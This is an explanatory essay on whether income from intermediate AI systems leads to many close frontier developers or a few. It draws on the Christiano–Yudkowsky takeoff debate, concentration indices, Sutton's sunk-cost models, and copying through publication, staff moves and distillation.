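# How the usefulness of intermediate AI systems shapes competition and concentration

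## The question and the measures it needs

Technologies differ in when they begin to earn money. An *incrementally useful* technology earns money even in unfinished or weaker versions. Carmakers in the 1890s, for example, sold slow, unreliable machines, and those sales helped pay for better ones. An *all-or-nothing* technology earns nothing until it works in full, like a tunnel under a strait, which can't carry trains until its two ends meet.

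Many developers of artificial intelligence aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do anything a human mind can do. On the way they build *intermediate systems*, which fall short of that goal but can already be sold or used. The question is how these systems affect competition, specifically how many organisations end up as *frontier developers*, whose best model is at or near the highest capability available at the time, and how far apart those developers are.

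Early income might matter because it reduces how much money a firm must raise from outside. Suppose a technology takes four stages to build and each stage costs $100 million. If nothing sells before the end, a firm must raise the whole $400 million from outside. If each of the first three stages brings in $60 million before the next begins, the firm must raise only $220 million. That makes development easier for a newcomer, but the leader collects the same kind of income, probably more of it. This arithmetic alone therefore doesn't show whether the number of competitors will grow or shrink.

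### Where the question arose

The question grew out of a dispute over whether AGI will arrive suddenly, through a breakthrough in one small group, or gradually, through many improvements across the economy. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued for gradual arrival, and the economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that one team could leap far ahead. The dispute bears on the number of competitors because a team that makes a sudden breakthrough may have no close rivals for a time, whereas a team that makes a small improvement usually has rivals with something nearly as good.

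The research group AI Impacts tried to measure how sudden an advance is. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that lifts some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same gain. Computer chess had one of a little over five years in 2007. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around five, though its investigation was unfinished. It found no convincing reason to expect AGI to be an exception, but called the matter open. The count leaves out measures that rise from zero when the first device of its kind appears.

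Many participants in this debate worried that a large jump might give one party a *decisive strategic advantage*. Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition of it as technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. The opposite outcome is a *multipolar* one. *Event* (Grace 2015), which announced a workshop AI Impacts held with Hanson, described multipolar futures as ones in which many similarly influential agents persist and no single winner takes all.

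The workshop produced AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*. Its first item assumes that AI software resembles other software, and proposes finding out how concentrated software developers typically are, how far ahead the leading team tends to be, how often the lead changes and how much a lead in one subsystem produces a lead overall. Another item proposes collecting records of how unevenly past AI successes arrived, as a guide to whether a single project could gain a substantial advantage. A third concerns whether a team that built working emulations of human brains years before anyone else would acquire and keep extreme influence. The list contains no answers, and no item singles out the income from unfinished systems, although such income could affect the number of developers, the size of the lead and how long it lasts.

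Another early document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, grew out of work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. It describes a cycle in which, once AI leaves the laboratory, even small improvements in performance become worth large sums and so prompt more investment in research. It also describes opposing forces in software markets. Copies cost almost nothing and customers are worldwide, which helps to concentrate wealth, but the lower cost of entering the market might help start-ups compete with established products. The survey treats the balance between these forces as a question for research.

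### Three properties that are easy to confuse

A technology can have any one of these three properties without the other two: unfinished versions earn money, progress comes in jumps, and a single winner takes the final prize. People arguing about AI competition often treat the three as one.

Cars are incrementally useful, but they improved mostly in small steps and many companies still make them. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes both cars and electricity as technologies that nobody "won" in any lasting sense. Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country has electricity today.

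*Lumpiness* is the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. It matters here because a team that makes a large advance might jump well ahead of the others, as Hanson's *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* explains. Nuclear weapons are a lumpy case. They multiplied the explosive power of a given weight of bomb in one step, and a half-built bomb was of no use. Yet the United States did not remain the only country with the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the United States, and Britain followed in 1952.

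The Ansari X Prize is an example of a single prize without the other two properties. It offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed craft to the edge of space twice within two weeks. The team that won it in 2004 worked up to the required height through a series of test flights, none of which earned any of the prize money. A rival that managed the same feat a month later would have received nothing.

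Smooth progress does not guarantee early income either. AI Impacts gives the example of a word processor. A programmer may write the code at a steady pace, but the half-written program is not a useful precursor to the finished one. Steady technical progress can also cause a sudden jump in value when it crosses a threshold, as when boats that improve a little every year become good enough to reach the next island.

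An economic reply to the argument from thresholds is that competitors who see a threshold coming will spend heavily to cross it. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel slightly faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who can now reach only 100 metres per second would pay to cross that threshold even if the better gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. Bullet speed would then jump, but value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts offers this as theory and does not know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons fit the theory, since they greatly increased explosive power per unit of weight but not obviously cost-effectiveness. By the same reasoning, a jump in an AI system's test scores may not bring an equal jump in profit.

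### Entry, sunk cost and spillover

*Entry* occurs when a new organisation starts to compete, at its own cost. The OECD notes that economists have argued for decades over what counts as a barrier to entry. Some hold that an obstacle is not a barrier if existing firms faced it too. By that standard, the cost of training a frontier model would not be a barrier even if it kept everyone else out, because the incumbents also had to pay it. Because the definition is disputed, it is safer to count the organisations that entered and measure what they spent to do so.

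A lack of new entrants is ambiguous. Oxera's *Deconstructing entry barriers* (2018), a paper from an economics consultancy, points out that where profits are low, a lack of recent entry is consistent with active competition among existing firms. Outsiders may see no reason to enter. Interpreting a count of entrants therefore requires data on the industry's profits.

*Sunk costs* are costs that a firm cannot recover even if it leaves the market. For an AI developer, the costs of the electricity and staff time used in a training run are sunk. The cost of the chips is only partly sunk, because the firm can sell them or rent them out. An incumbent has already spent the money and will stay as long as its income covers its running costs, while a potential entrant can still choose not to spend it.

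A *spillover* is knowledge gained by one firm that lowers other firms' costs. It may spread through published research, through staff who change employers, or through an *open-weight model*, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Future of Life Institute's survey links spillovers directly to the number of competitors. According to the survey, several AI projects are more likely to advance together if progress is slow, if they share more of the necessary innovations and tools, and if none of them needs resources that are hard to buy, such as specialised hardware.

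### Concentration

*Concentration* is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Five firms with 20 per cent of the market each give an index of 5 × 20² = 2,000. Three firms with 50, 30 and 20 per cent give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. The index approaches zero when many small firms share the market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises both when firms disappear and when the remaining firms become more unequal in size.

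The Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000) calculates an index of 1,000 for a market of ten equal firms. In general, a market of *n* equal firms has an index of 10,000 divided by *n*, so a market with an index of 3,800 is as concentrated as one with about 2.6 equal firms. According to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), American competition authorities generally regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They would therefore generally regard a market of five equal firms, which has an index of 2,000, as highly concentrated.

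Every such figure depends on how the analyst defines the market. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (Snyder, 2024) gives the example of Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, who told the US Congress in July 2020 that the company had less than 1 per cent of a $25 trillion global retail market. That market included shops as well as online sales, and Amazon's share of online sales alone was far larger. The same problem arises in AI, where consumer chatbots, coding tools and access to models for other companies' software may each have a different leader. Adding them together can hide a dominant position in one of them.

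### Distance from the leader

Market shares are a poor measure of how close competitors are in ability. Two other measures describe that distance. The *time lag* is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same level of ability. The *capability gap* is the difference in their measured ability on the same day. Measuring the gap requires a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks.

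The two measures can move apart. Suppose a follower retraces the leader's path exactly *L* months later, while the leader gains *r* points a month. Then

capability gap = *r* × *L*

If a follower is six months behind the leader and both gain 2 points a month, the gap is 12 points. If the pace doubles, the gap grows to 24 points, although the follower is still six months behind. A report that the leader is "pulling away" may therefore mean only that the whole field has sped up. If the leader stalls, the gap closes within six months.

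*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a true break in the trend from progress that is continuous but very fast. Fast continuous progress is enough to turn a short lag into a wide gap. With a lump, by contrast, the gap opens in a day, and the lag depends on how soon the follower finds or copies the same advance. Nobody can measure the lag at the leader's newest level until a follower reaches that level. Until then, the time since the leader reached it is only a minimum.

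The number of firms in a market is also a separate measure from the number at its frontier. A company that sells access to somebody else's open-weight model competes for customers without being a frontier developer. A laboratory that keeps its best system for its own use may be at the frontier but have no market share. Any count of frontier developers also needs a stated limit on how far they can trail the leader. If four followers trail by two, five, seven and fourteen months, a six-month limit gives three frontier developers, including the leader, and a twelve-month limit gives four.

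### Three rival answers

One view is that useful intermediate systems attract many developers and keep them close in capability, since each system earns enough to fund the next and is only a little better than what rivals already have. A second view is that these systems fund a race only a few developers can afford, with the income from each generation going into a more expensive successor. A third view is that they let the leader extend its lead by using them in its own research. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this feedback with programmers at OpenAI who finish their software a little faster with the help of Codex, the company's coding tool.

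## The view that useful steps bring many developers who stay close together

*Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is about how abruptly powerful AI will arrive, but its reasoning can also help predict how many developers there will be. The full argument has three premises. First, a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so when many people are trying, somebody builds the worse version first. Second, the worse version earns money, and outsiders see from its sales that the field is profitable. Third, a follower can copy each step for less than the leader spent on it. Christiano argued mainly about the earlier versions and their profits. The third premise comes from the economics of spillovers, and without it the leader might collect the income from every step alone.

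Christiano argues that if a developer can raise enough money to train a system powerful enough to take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed the economy. That earlier developer would have had six months of enormous profits, so investors would not have passed up the opportunity. The same reasoning applies to the earlier system and its own predecessor, and so on back to products already on sale. A newcomer can enter the market with any of these earlier products.

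Copying then determines how far behind the newcomers are. Suppose the leader spends *C* to reach some level of ability, and the cost of reaching that same level halves every *h* months as methods and chips improve. A follower with a smaller budget *B* can afford the level after

time lag = *h* × log₂(*C* / *B*)

If the leader spent $100 million on a system, the follower has $25 million and the cost of building that system halves every eight months, the follower can match it after 16 months. If the follower can also copy enough of the leader's work to halve its own cost, it can do so after eight. Far more organisations can raise $25 million than $100 million, so falling costs add entrants as well as shortening the lag. But the lag depends on the ratio of the two budgets. If the leader multiplies its spending by ten and the follower's budget stays the same, the lag grows by about 27 months.

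Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He would count progress as gradual if world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, doubled within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

### Small advances and small leads

Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from the history of innovation. He holds that most of the value of innovation lies in many small advances, with a few larger ones among them. Many small advances keep competitors close partly for a statistical reason. Suppose 100 points of progress arrive as *n* equal advances, and chance alone decides which of two teams gets each one. The typical lead at the end, measured as one standard deviation, is 100/√*n* points. With four advances it is 50 points, with a hundred it is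 10, and with ten thousand it is 1. Copying would shrink these leads, while a team that was consistently better at finding advances would have a larger one.

Hanson gave his evidence in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. In a record of the best locomotive at each date from about 1800, speed and energy efficiency rose fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. He added that a big insight usually needs many small matching ones before it works, which smooths progress further. He also pointed to academic citations. Most papers receive few, and the most-cited papers account for a relatively small share of the total. This pattern is almost the same in every field, so he expected it in machine learning too.

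The citation evidence is weaker than it looks, because finding the same pattern in every field may mean either that all fields are equally lumpy or that citations can't detect the difference. Hanson acknowledged in his earlier post on lumpiness that researchers might cite a paper according to its rank within its field, whatever the size of the advance, in which case even a very lumpy field would produce the usual curve. He thought this unlikely and suggested looking at patents as well. The locomotive evidence is more direct, but it covers only one kind of machine.

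The standard counterexample is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016. Hanson accepts that it was a large single advance but thinks it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He has argued that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Christiano conceded more. After working through the programs' strength ratings, he judged that DeepMind's later Go programs were probably about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and he explained this by noting that very few people had worked on Go before a large laboratory took it up. If he is right, jumps of that size should become less common wherever many well-funded teams already compete.

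In the same interview, Hanson said human-level AI was at least a century away. Progress since then has been far faster than that forecast implied. This is evidence against his view of the pace, but it does not settle how lumpy progress is, because many small advances can also arrive quickly.

### Many services or one general system

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a commentary on the engineer Eric Drexler's book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Hanson distinguishes lumpy innovation, in which individual advances are large, from lumpy tasks. Tasks are lumpy when one system must do many of them together because dividing the work would be much less efficient. A field could have either kind of lumpiness without the other.

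Drexler expects general intelligence to take the form of many separate services, such as translation, image recognition or testing other software, often supplied by different firms. Even learning a new task and performing it would be separate services. A newcomer could then enter the market with one good service and buy the rest. This would support many AI suppliers, although few of them might be frontier developers.

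The critics Hanson quotes doubt that the work divides so neatly. The AI researcher Rohin Shah expected separate services to come first, since they need less computing power, but thought a single system would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. He pointed to computer vision and language processing, where systems trained as a whole had beaten systems assembled from designed parts. Another objection was that services needing similar faculties would be cheaper to merge. Hanson answered with the economics of "make or buy". A firm tends to make whatever needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract, and to buy other things. For this reason, he wrote, most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge.

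The critics have been more accurate than Drexler on this point. A single model now translates, writes code and interprets images, jobs that Drexler's examples gave to separate services. Tasks have proved lumpy, at least at the frontier, so a newcomer there must build a general system. Yet several companies sell such systems, as one would expect if tasks are lumpy but innovation is not. Drexler's picture does fit the businesses that rent those general models and build specialised products on them.

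### Whether a nearly finished version is nearly as good

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long expected AI to overtake humans abruptly, debated *Takeoff speeds* with Christiano in September 2021. He granted that inventions have precursors but objected that a precursor with almost all of the parts may have almost none of the effect. The first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, at the University of Chicago in 1942, had a very close precursor in the same pile an hour earlier, which did not yet sustain one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but none was a powered aeroplane that flew at a fifth of its speed.

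A small difference in the design of a nuclear pile can make a large difference in its output if it moves the pile across a threshold. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. After *n* generations, the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of *kⁿ*. Over ten thousand generations, a *k* of 0.999 divides the number of neutrons by about 22,000, while a *k* of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. Yudkowsky suspected that AI capable of improving AI would have a similar threshold.

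Christiano replied that the Flyer itself had little economic effect. Aircraft needed much more work before they mattered, and aviation became an industry during that work. Because the first machine promised so little money, few people had been trying to fly. He called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument, but said the Manhattan Project still took years and, by his estimate, tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for roughly 35 per cent of the world's munitions spending. He thought it would have taken several more years and tens of billions more to make the bomb a significant improvement in destruction per dollar.

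Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued about chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build spacecraft, which suggests that a modest change in design can greatly increase ability. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for making technology, whereas companies select AI systems for usefulness and would not overlook an easy gain. Alexander compares evolution here to a company that forgot to set up a sales department and then went from almost no sales to millions overnight. Yudkowsky replied that brains selected for chipping handaxes turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. If intelligence has a general core like this, its effects will not be spread over many small steps, however eager the designers are for profit.

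Historical evidence does not settle the disagreement. AI Impacts' later survey of 38 technological trends found ten events that caused large, well-supported jumps, but the researchers had picked trends where they hoped to find jumps, so the proportion overstates how common they are. Language models have so far followed Christiano's pattern, since each generation good enough to sell had a weaker predecessor that people also used, but there could still be a threshold at a level nobody has reached.

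### Whether the worse version draws anyone in

A precursor may exist without making much money. Yudkowsky argued that regulation keeps many useful inventions off the market, and doubted that the average person would be able to buy a self-driving car before AI became powerful enough to destroy the world. He also thought that investors might crowd into one branch of AI while the decisive advance came from another. In 1903, for example, plenty of money went into machines for travel, but hardly any into aeroplanes. Christiano answered that bigger returns usually attract more people, though he was less sure of this than of his claim that valuable inventions take a lot of work.

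The market for coding tools has since provided a test. In 2021 Christiano guessed that OpenAI's Codex might quickly reach an income below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would have meant less than about $160 million in 2025. Yudkowsky said he would not be greatly surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. In November 2025, six months after its general release, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code reached sales at a rate of $1 billion a year. Income therefore rose much faster than Christiano had guessed. But Claude Code had weaker predecessors and direct competitors, as his broader argument required.

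Some evidence also suggests that a useful product attracts entrants. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and xAI, Mistral, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek all started during the following year. The timing does not prove that ChatGPT was the cause, and the prospect of AGI may have attracted the founders more than subscription income did.

A more serious problem is that cheap copying can destroy the income that is supposed to attract newcomers. Yudkowsky remarked that when an industry has more than one competitor, its earnings may be much smaller than the value it produces. Suppose a leader spends $300 million on a new model and earns $50 million a month, after running costs, until a follower matches it and competition drives the price down to running costs. The leader needs six months to recover its money. If copying lets the follower catch up in three months, the leader loses $150 million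 and may not pay for the next model, which leaves the follower with nothing new to copy. The case for many close rivals therefore depends on copying being cheap but not too fast, or on customers staying with the leader after cheaper substitutes appear.

### How followers copy

Published research is the oldest way for followers to catch up. A follower can learn from a paper which method worked, skip most of the failed experiments, and pay only for its own version. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Open-weight models save a follower more work, because it can start from the finished parameters. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, with both its weights and an account of its training. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's final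 stage of training at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the last training run of the underlying model. Neither figure includes the earlier research, so they understate what a newcomer would have to spend. Leaders can make it harder to catch up this way by publishing less, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its report on GPT-4.

Employees who change companies bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed and how to keep a long training run stable. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In February 2025 Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion that July before it had released a product. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret lawsuits restrict what people may take with them, but California, where many of these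 companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Hiring people for this knowledge can still be expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At such prices, much of what a follower would save by hiring these employees goes to the employees themselves.

*Distillation* means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, records the answers, discards the poor ones and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves the follower much of the cost of writing examples by hand and discovering good training methods. It still needs a reasonably capable model to train and the computers to train it on. Developers also openly distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

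Distilling a competitor's model without permission has become a major source of dispute. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and a million tokens cost $15, 16 million answers would cost only $480,000. Anthropic says competitors can gain powerful capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development.

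In September, three American security agencies went further in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They accused six firms of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of those firms' development strategy. They also accused DeepSeek of using distillation to train R1 and the model it was built on. DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek's low published training costs reflect copied answers as well as its own methods.

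These accusations establish less about the size of distillation's effect. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the agencies' public summary states that distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost but does not quantify either. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since attributed campaigns to seven laboratories, but the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. Sixteen million exchanges could be a large part of a model's later training or a modest supplement to it.

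Leaders use terms of service and regional bans to restrict distillation, and they close suspicious accounts. They can also hide a model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful training material. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, explains that direct extraction may be simple enough to stop. But followers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, and these purchases are harder to prevent. A developer can prevent both for its best model by withholding it from the public, but it then gives up the sales.

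A follower that copies nothing from a particular leader still benefits as the cost of reaching a given capability falls. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central estimate, a training run that needs $100 million of computing today would need about $35 million in a year and $12.5 million in two, even if chips became no cheaper. These savings come from better methods, so they reach a follower only if it learns or rediscovers those methods.

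Using a model has become cheaper still. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. This helps companies that build products on other firms' models, and it makes distillation cheaper. It also leaves very little revenue for a follower that reaches the same level two years late. The leader doesn't get these savings at the newest level, because nobody has yet found a cheaper method and the first training run there may cost more than the one for the previous level.

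### What would set this view apart

Short time lags alone would not confirm this view, because a race between a few very rich companies could also be close. The view also predicts that the number of frontier developers should grow as income from intermediate systems grows, and that organisations founded late with modest budgets should keep reaching levels the leader held only months before. If the only companies that keep up are those that can match the leader's spending, cheap copying has less effect than the argument requires. The lead should also change hands fairly often, since no single advance is worth much or stays exclusive for long.

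The restrictions on copying offer a sharper test of whether copying keeps developers close. If it does, followers who relied on a leader's outputs should fall further behind as leaders close accounts, hide reasoning and publish less. If their time lags stay the same, either the restrictions have failed or these followers had other ways to keep up, such as their own research or the general fall in costs.

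## The view that useful steps pay for a race only a few can afford

If most customers want the best AI model, each developer must spend its income from intermediate systems on the next model to keep those customers, so the cost of staying at the frontier rises with sales. AI could then bring in revenue at every stage and still support only a handful of frontier developers.

The theory behind this view comes mainly from the economist John Sutton. He set it out in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) and extended it to research-intensive industries in *Technology and Market Structure* (1998).

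### Costs that firms choose for themselves

Sutton distinguished two kinds of sunk cost. *Exogenous* sunk costs depend on the technology, like the price of the smallest factory that can produce efficiently. *Endogenous* sunk costs are those a firm chooses to incur to make its product more attractive, mainly research and advertising.

Where only exogenous costs matter, a growing market makes room for more firms. *The Economics of Entry* (2001), a policy paper on telecommunications, gives Sutton's formula for this case:

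*N* = √(*S* / *κ*)

Here *N* is the number of firms, *S* is the total amount buyers spend and *κ* is the sunk cost of entry. If entry costs $1 billion, the market supports three firms when buyers spend $9 billion and six when they spend $36 billion.

Endogenous costs, which are costs that firms choose, such as spending on quality, weaken the link between market size and the number of firms. A better product brings in more extra sales in a larger market, so every firm has more reason to spend on quality. That spending can absorb income that would otherwise have supported new entrants.

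Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where the main endogenous cost was advertising. In a study of British manufacturing, George Symeonidis found that larger markets were less concentrated in industries with exogenous sunk costs, but not in those where firms spent heavily on research or advertising. American long-distance telephone service is a looser illustration. *The Economics of Entry* reports that buyers spent about $99 billion on it in 1999, yet its HHI was 2,314, as concentrated as a market of about four equal firms. But AT&T was a former monopoly that was still losing customers, and the index had fallen from 8,145 in 1984, when the company held 90 per cent of the market.

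### Why the size of the market can drop out

A simple version of Sutton's model shows how the number of firms can stop depending on the size of the market. It assumes that

- buyers spend a fixed total, *S*, and choose the product with the most quality per dollar;
- all firms have the same costs, and serving one more customer costs the same whatever the quality;
- each firm first decides whether to enter, then chooses its quality, and then chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given (economists call this last stage *Cournot competition*);
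- reaching quality *u* costs *F* = *A* × *u*^*β*, and there are no other fixed costs.

The exponent *β* is the elasticity of the fixed cost with respect to quality, so raising quality by 1 per cent raises the fixed cost by about *β* per cent.

With *N* equal firms, each has sales of *S*/*N*. Under Cournot competition, a fraction 1/*N* of the price is profit over running costs, so each firm earns *S*/*N*² before it pays for quality. A firm whose quality is *k* times that of its rivals gets a share of sales equal to

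*s* = 1 − (*N* − 1) / (1 + (*N* − 1)*k*)

and earns *S* × *s*² before fixed costs. Starting from equal quality, a small percentage improvement therefore raises its earnings at a rate of 2*S*(*N* − 1)²/*N*³ and its costs at a rate of *βF*. Firms improve quality until these are equal:

2*S*(*N* − 1)² / *N*³ = *βF*

Firms also keep entering until earnings only just cover the fixed cost, which means *F* = *S*/*N*². Substituting this into the equation removes *S*:

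2(*N* − 1)² / *N* = *β*

If *β* is 2, the equation gives about 2.6 firms, so at most two can cover their costs. If *β* is 8, it gives about 5.8, so at most five can. Buyers could spend ten times as much without changing either limit, because each firm would also spend ten times as much on quality. With *β* at 8, each firm spends about $290 million in a $10 billion market and about $2.9 billion in a $100 billion market.

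Steeper costs leave room for more firms because firms stop spending sooner when extra spending brings little improvement, and the market can support more firms when each spends less. Suppose five equal firms each have 20 per cent of the market and just break even, and one of them doubles its spending on quality. If *β* is 2, its quality rises by 41 per cent and its market share rises to 40 per cent. Its earnings roughly quadruple while its fixed cost only doubles, so every firm wants to outspend the others and the market cannot support all five. If *β* is 8, the same spending improves quality by only 9 per cent and raises the firm's share to 25 per cent, so the firm loses money.

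Sutton's cost function includes a set-up cost that a firm must pay whatever its quality. With it, the equation above usually gives the number of firms that a very large market approaches, and a smaller market can have more or fewer. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) works through a case with *β* at 2 in which the market grows until it has room for just over three firms before firms start to compete on quality. As the market grows further, the number slowly falls towards 2.6. Buyers still benefit in this example, because quality rises faster than prices.

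The number of firms also depends on the assumed order of decisions. If firms choose quality and output at the same time, the equation becomes *N* = 1 + *β*, which gives three firms instead of 2.6, or nine instead of 5.8. The size of the market still doesn't affect the number.

Nobody knows *β* for AI. Researchers can predict fairly well how an AI model's test performance improves with computing power, but *β* also depends on how much more customers will pay for the improvement. A small rise in accuracy may be worth little in a chatbot but a great deal in a system that must complete a hundred steps without a mistake. The economic model also assumes that all surviving firms are equally good, so it predicts how many can stay at the frontier but not how far ahead the leader will be.

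### Natural oligopoly

Price competition can limit the number of firms even when fixed costs are very small. *Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) studied markets in which everyone agrees which product is better but richer customers will pay more for the difference. It showed that if the cost of serving a customer rises only slowly with quality, only a limited number of firms can sell at a profit. This limit depends on customers' tastes and incomes, and neither lower fixed costs nor a larger market can raise it.

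The reason is that the better products become too cheap. Suppose that serving a customer costs nothing and that incomes are spread evenly between $40,000 and $150,000. In Shaked and Sutton's model, the most profitable price for the best product attracts everyone with an income above some level that is no higher than $75,000. The maker of the second-best product then sets a price that would attract people with incomes down to $37,500 or less. That covers everyone who is left, so a third firm would have no customers even if it sold its product at cost.

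*Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (Shaked and Sutton, 1987) applies the same approach to research and advertising. It concludes that, with certain technologies and tastes, an industry must stay concentrated however large the economy becomes.

It is uncertain whether AI meets their condition on costs. Once a developer has trained a model, giving a better answer may cost little more than giving a worse one. But *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, use more computing power for each question. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that they cost on average about 31 times as much per token as other models. Running costs explain only part of this premium. DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI was charging $15 for its own, o1. If the best answers remain much more expensive to produce,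 many customers will prefer cheaper models even when all models are sold at cost, and the limit on the number of firms may disappear.

### The cost of training a frontier model

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, apply similar economics to *foundation models*, large AI models that firms can adapt to many uses. They divide a developer's costs into a large fixed cost to train the model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each area of use, and a low cost each time somebody uses it. The training cost does not rise with the number of customers, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer.

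Developers of general models also benefit from *economies of scope*, meaning that serving several markets together costs less than serving them separately. They can pay for a single training run with income from all the jobs the model can do, while a rival that serves only one market must recover its costs from that market alone.

Training costs have risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Du puts the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, at about $340 million. Korinek and Vipra also cite a finding that spending on computing for frontier systems roughly tripled each year for about fifteen years. At that rate, a model trained at the end of 2026 would cost roughly $2.5 billion. This is an extrapolation from GPT-4.5, and the trend may well have slowed.

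Such estimates, like DeepSeek's published figures, usually cover only the final training run, so the full cost of staying at the frontier is higher. Long extrapolations are even less reliable. Korinek and Vipra suggest that current trends could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, but at their growth rate, a cost of $130 million in 2023 would reach only about $350 billion in 2030. They also point out that spending on AI cannot grow faster than the whole economy forever.

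Rising costs need not reduce the number of developers, because sales are rising too. In the formula for exogenous costs, the number of firms depends on the ratio of market size to entry cost. If sales double each year while entry cost triples, the number of firms falls by about 18 per cent a year. If both triple, the number stays the same. Korinek and Vipra see a growing push towards *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, but they think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

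Korinek and Vipra think that rising investment requirements played an important part in the fate of several smaller companies. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. All three companies could raise enough money to start, but this did not secure them a place at the frontier. The costs of chip factories have escalated in a similar way.

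### Many competitors and very low prices

Korinek and Vipra's evidence on competition appears at first to support the opposite view. In September 2023, they described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of its competitors. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. OpenAI's best model had only about a 58 per cent chance of beating the one in fourth place. The third-placed company, xAI, was less than two years old.

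Prices were also falling. OpenAI had reduced the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in under 20 months. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought the leading laboratories were barely covering the cost of running their models, and compare this to *Bertrand competition*, in which firms with identical products undercut one another until the price equals the running cost.

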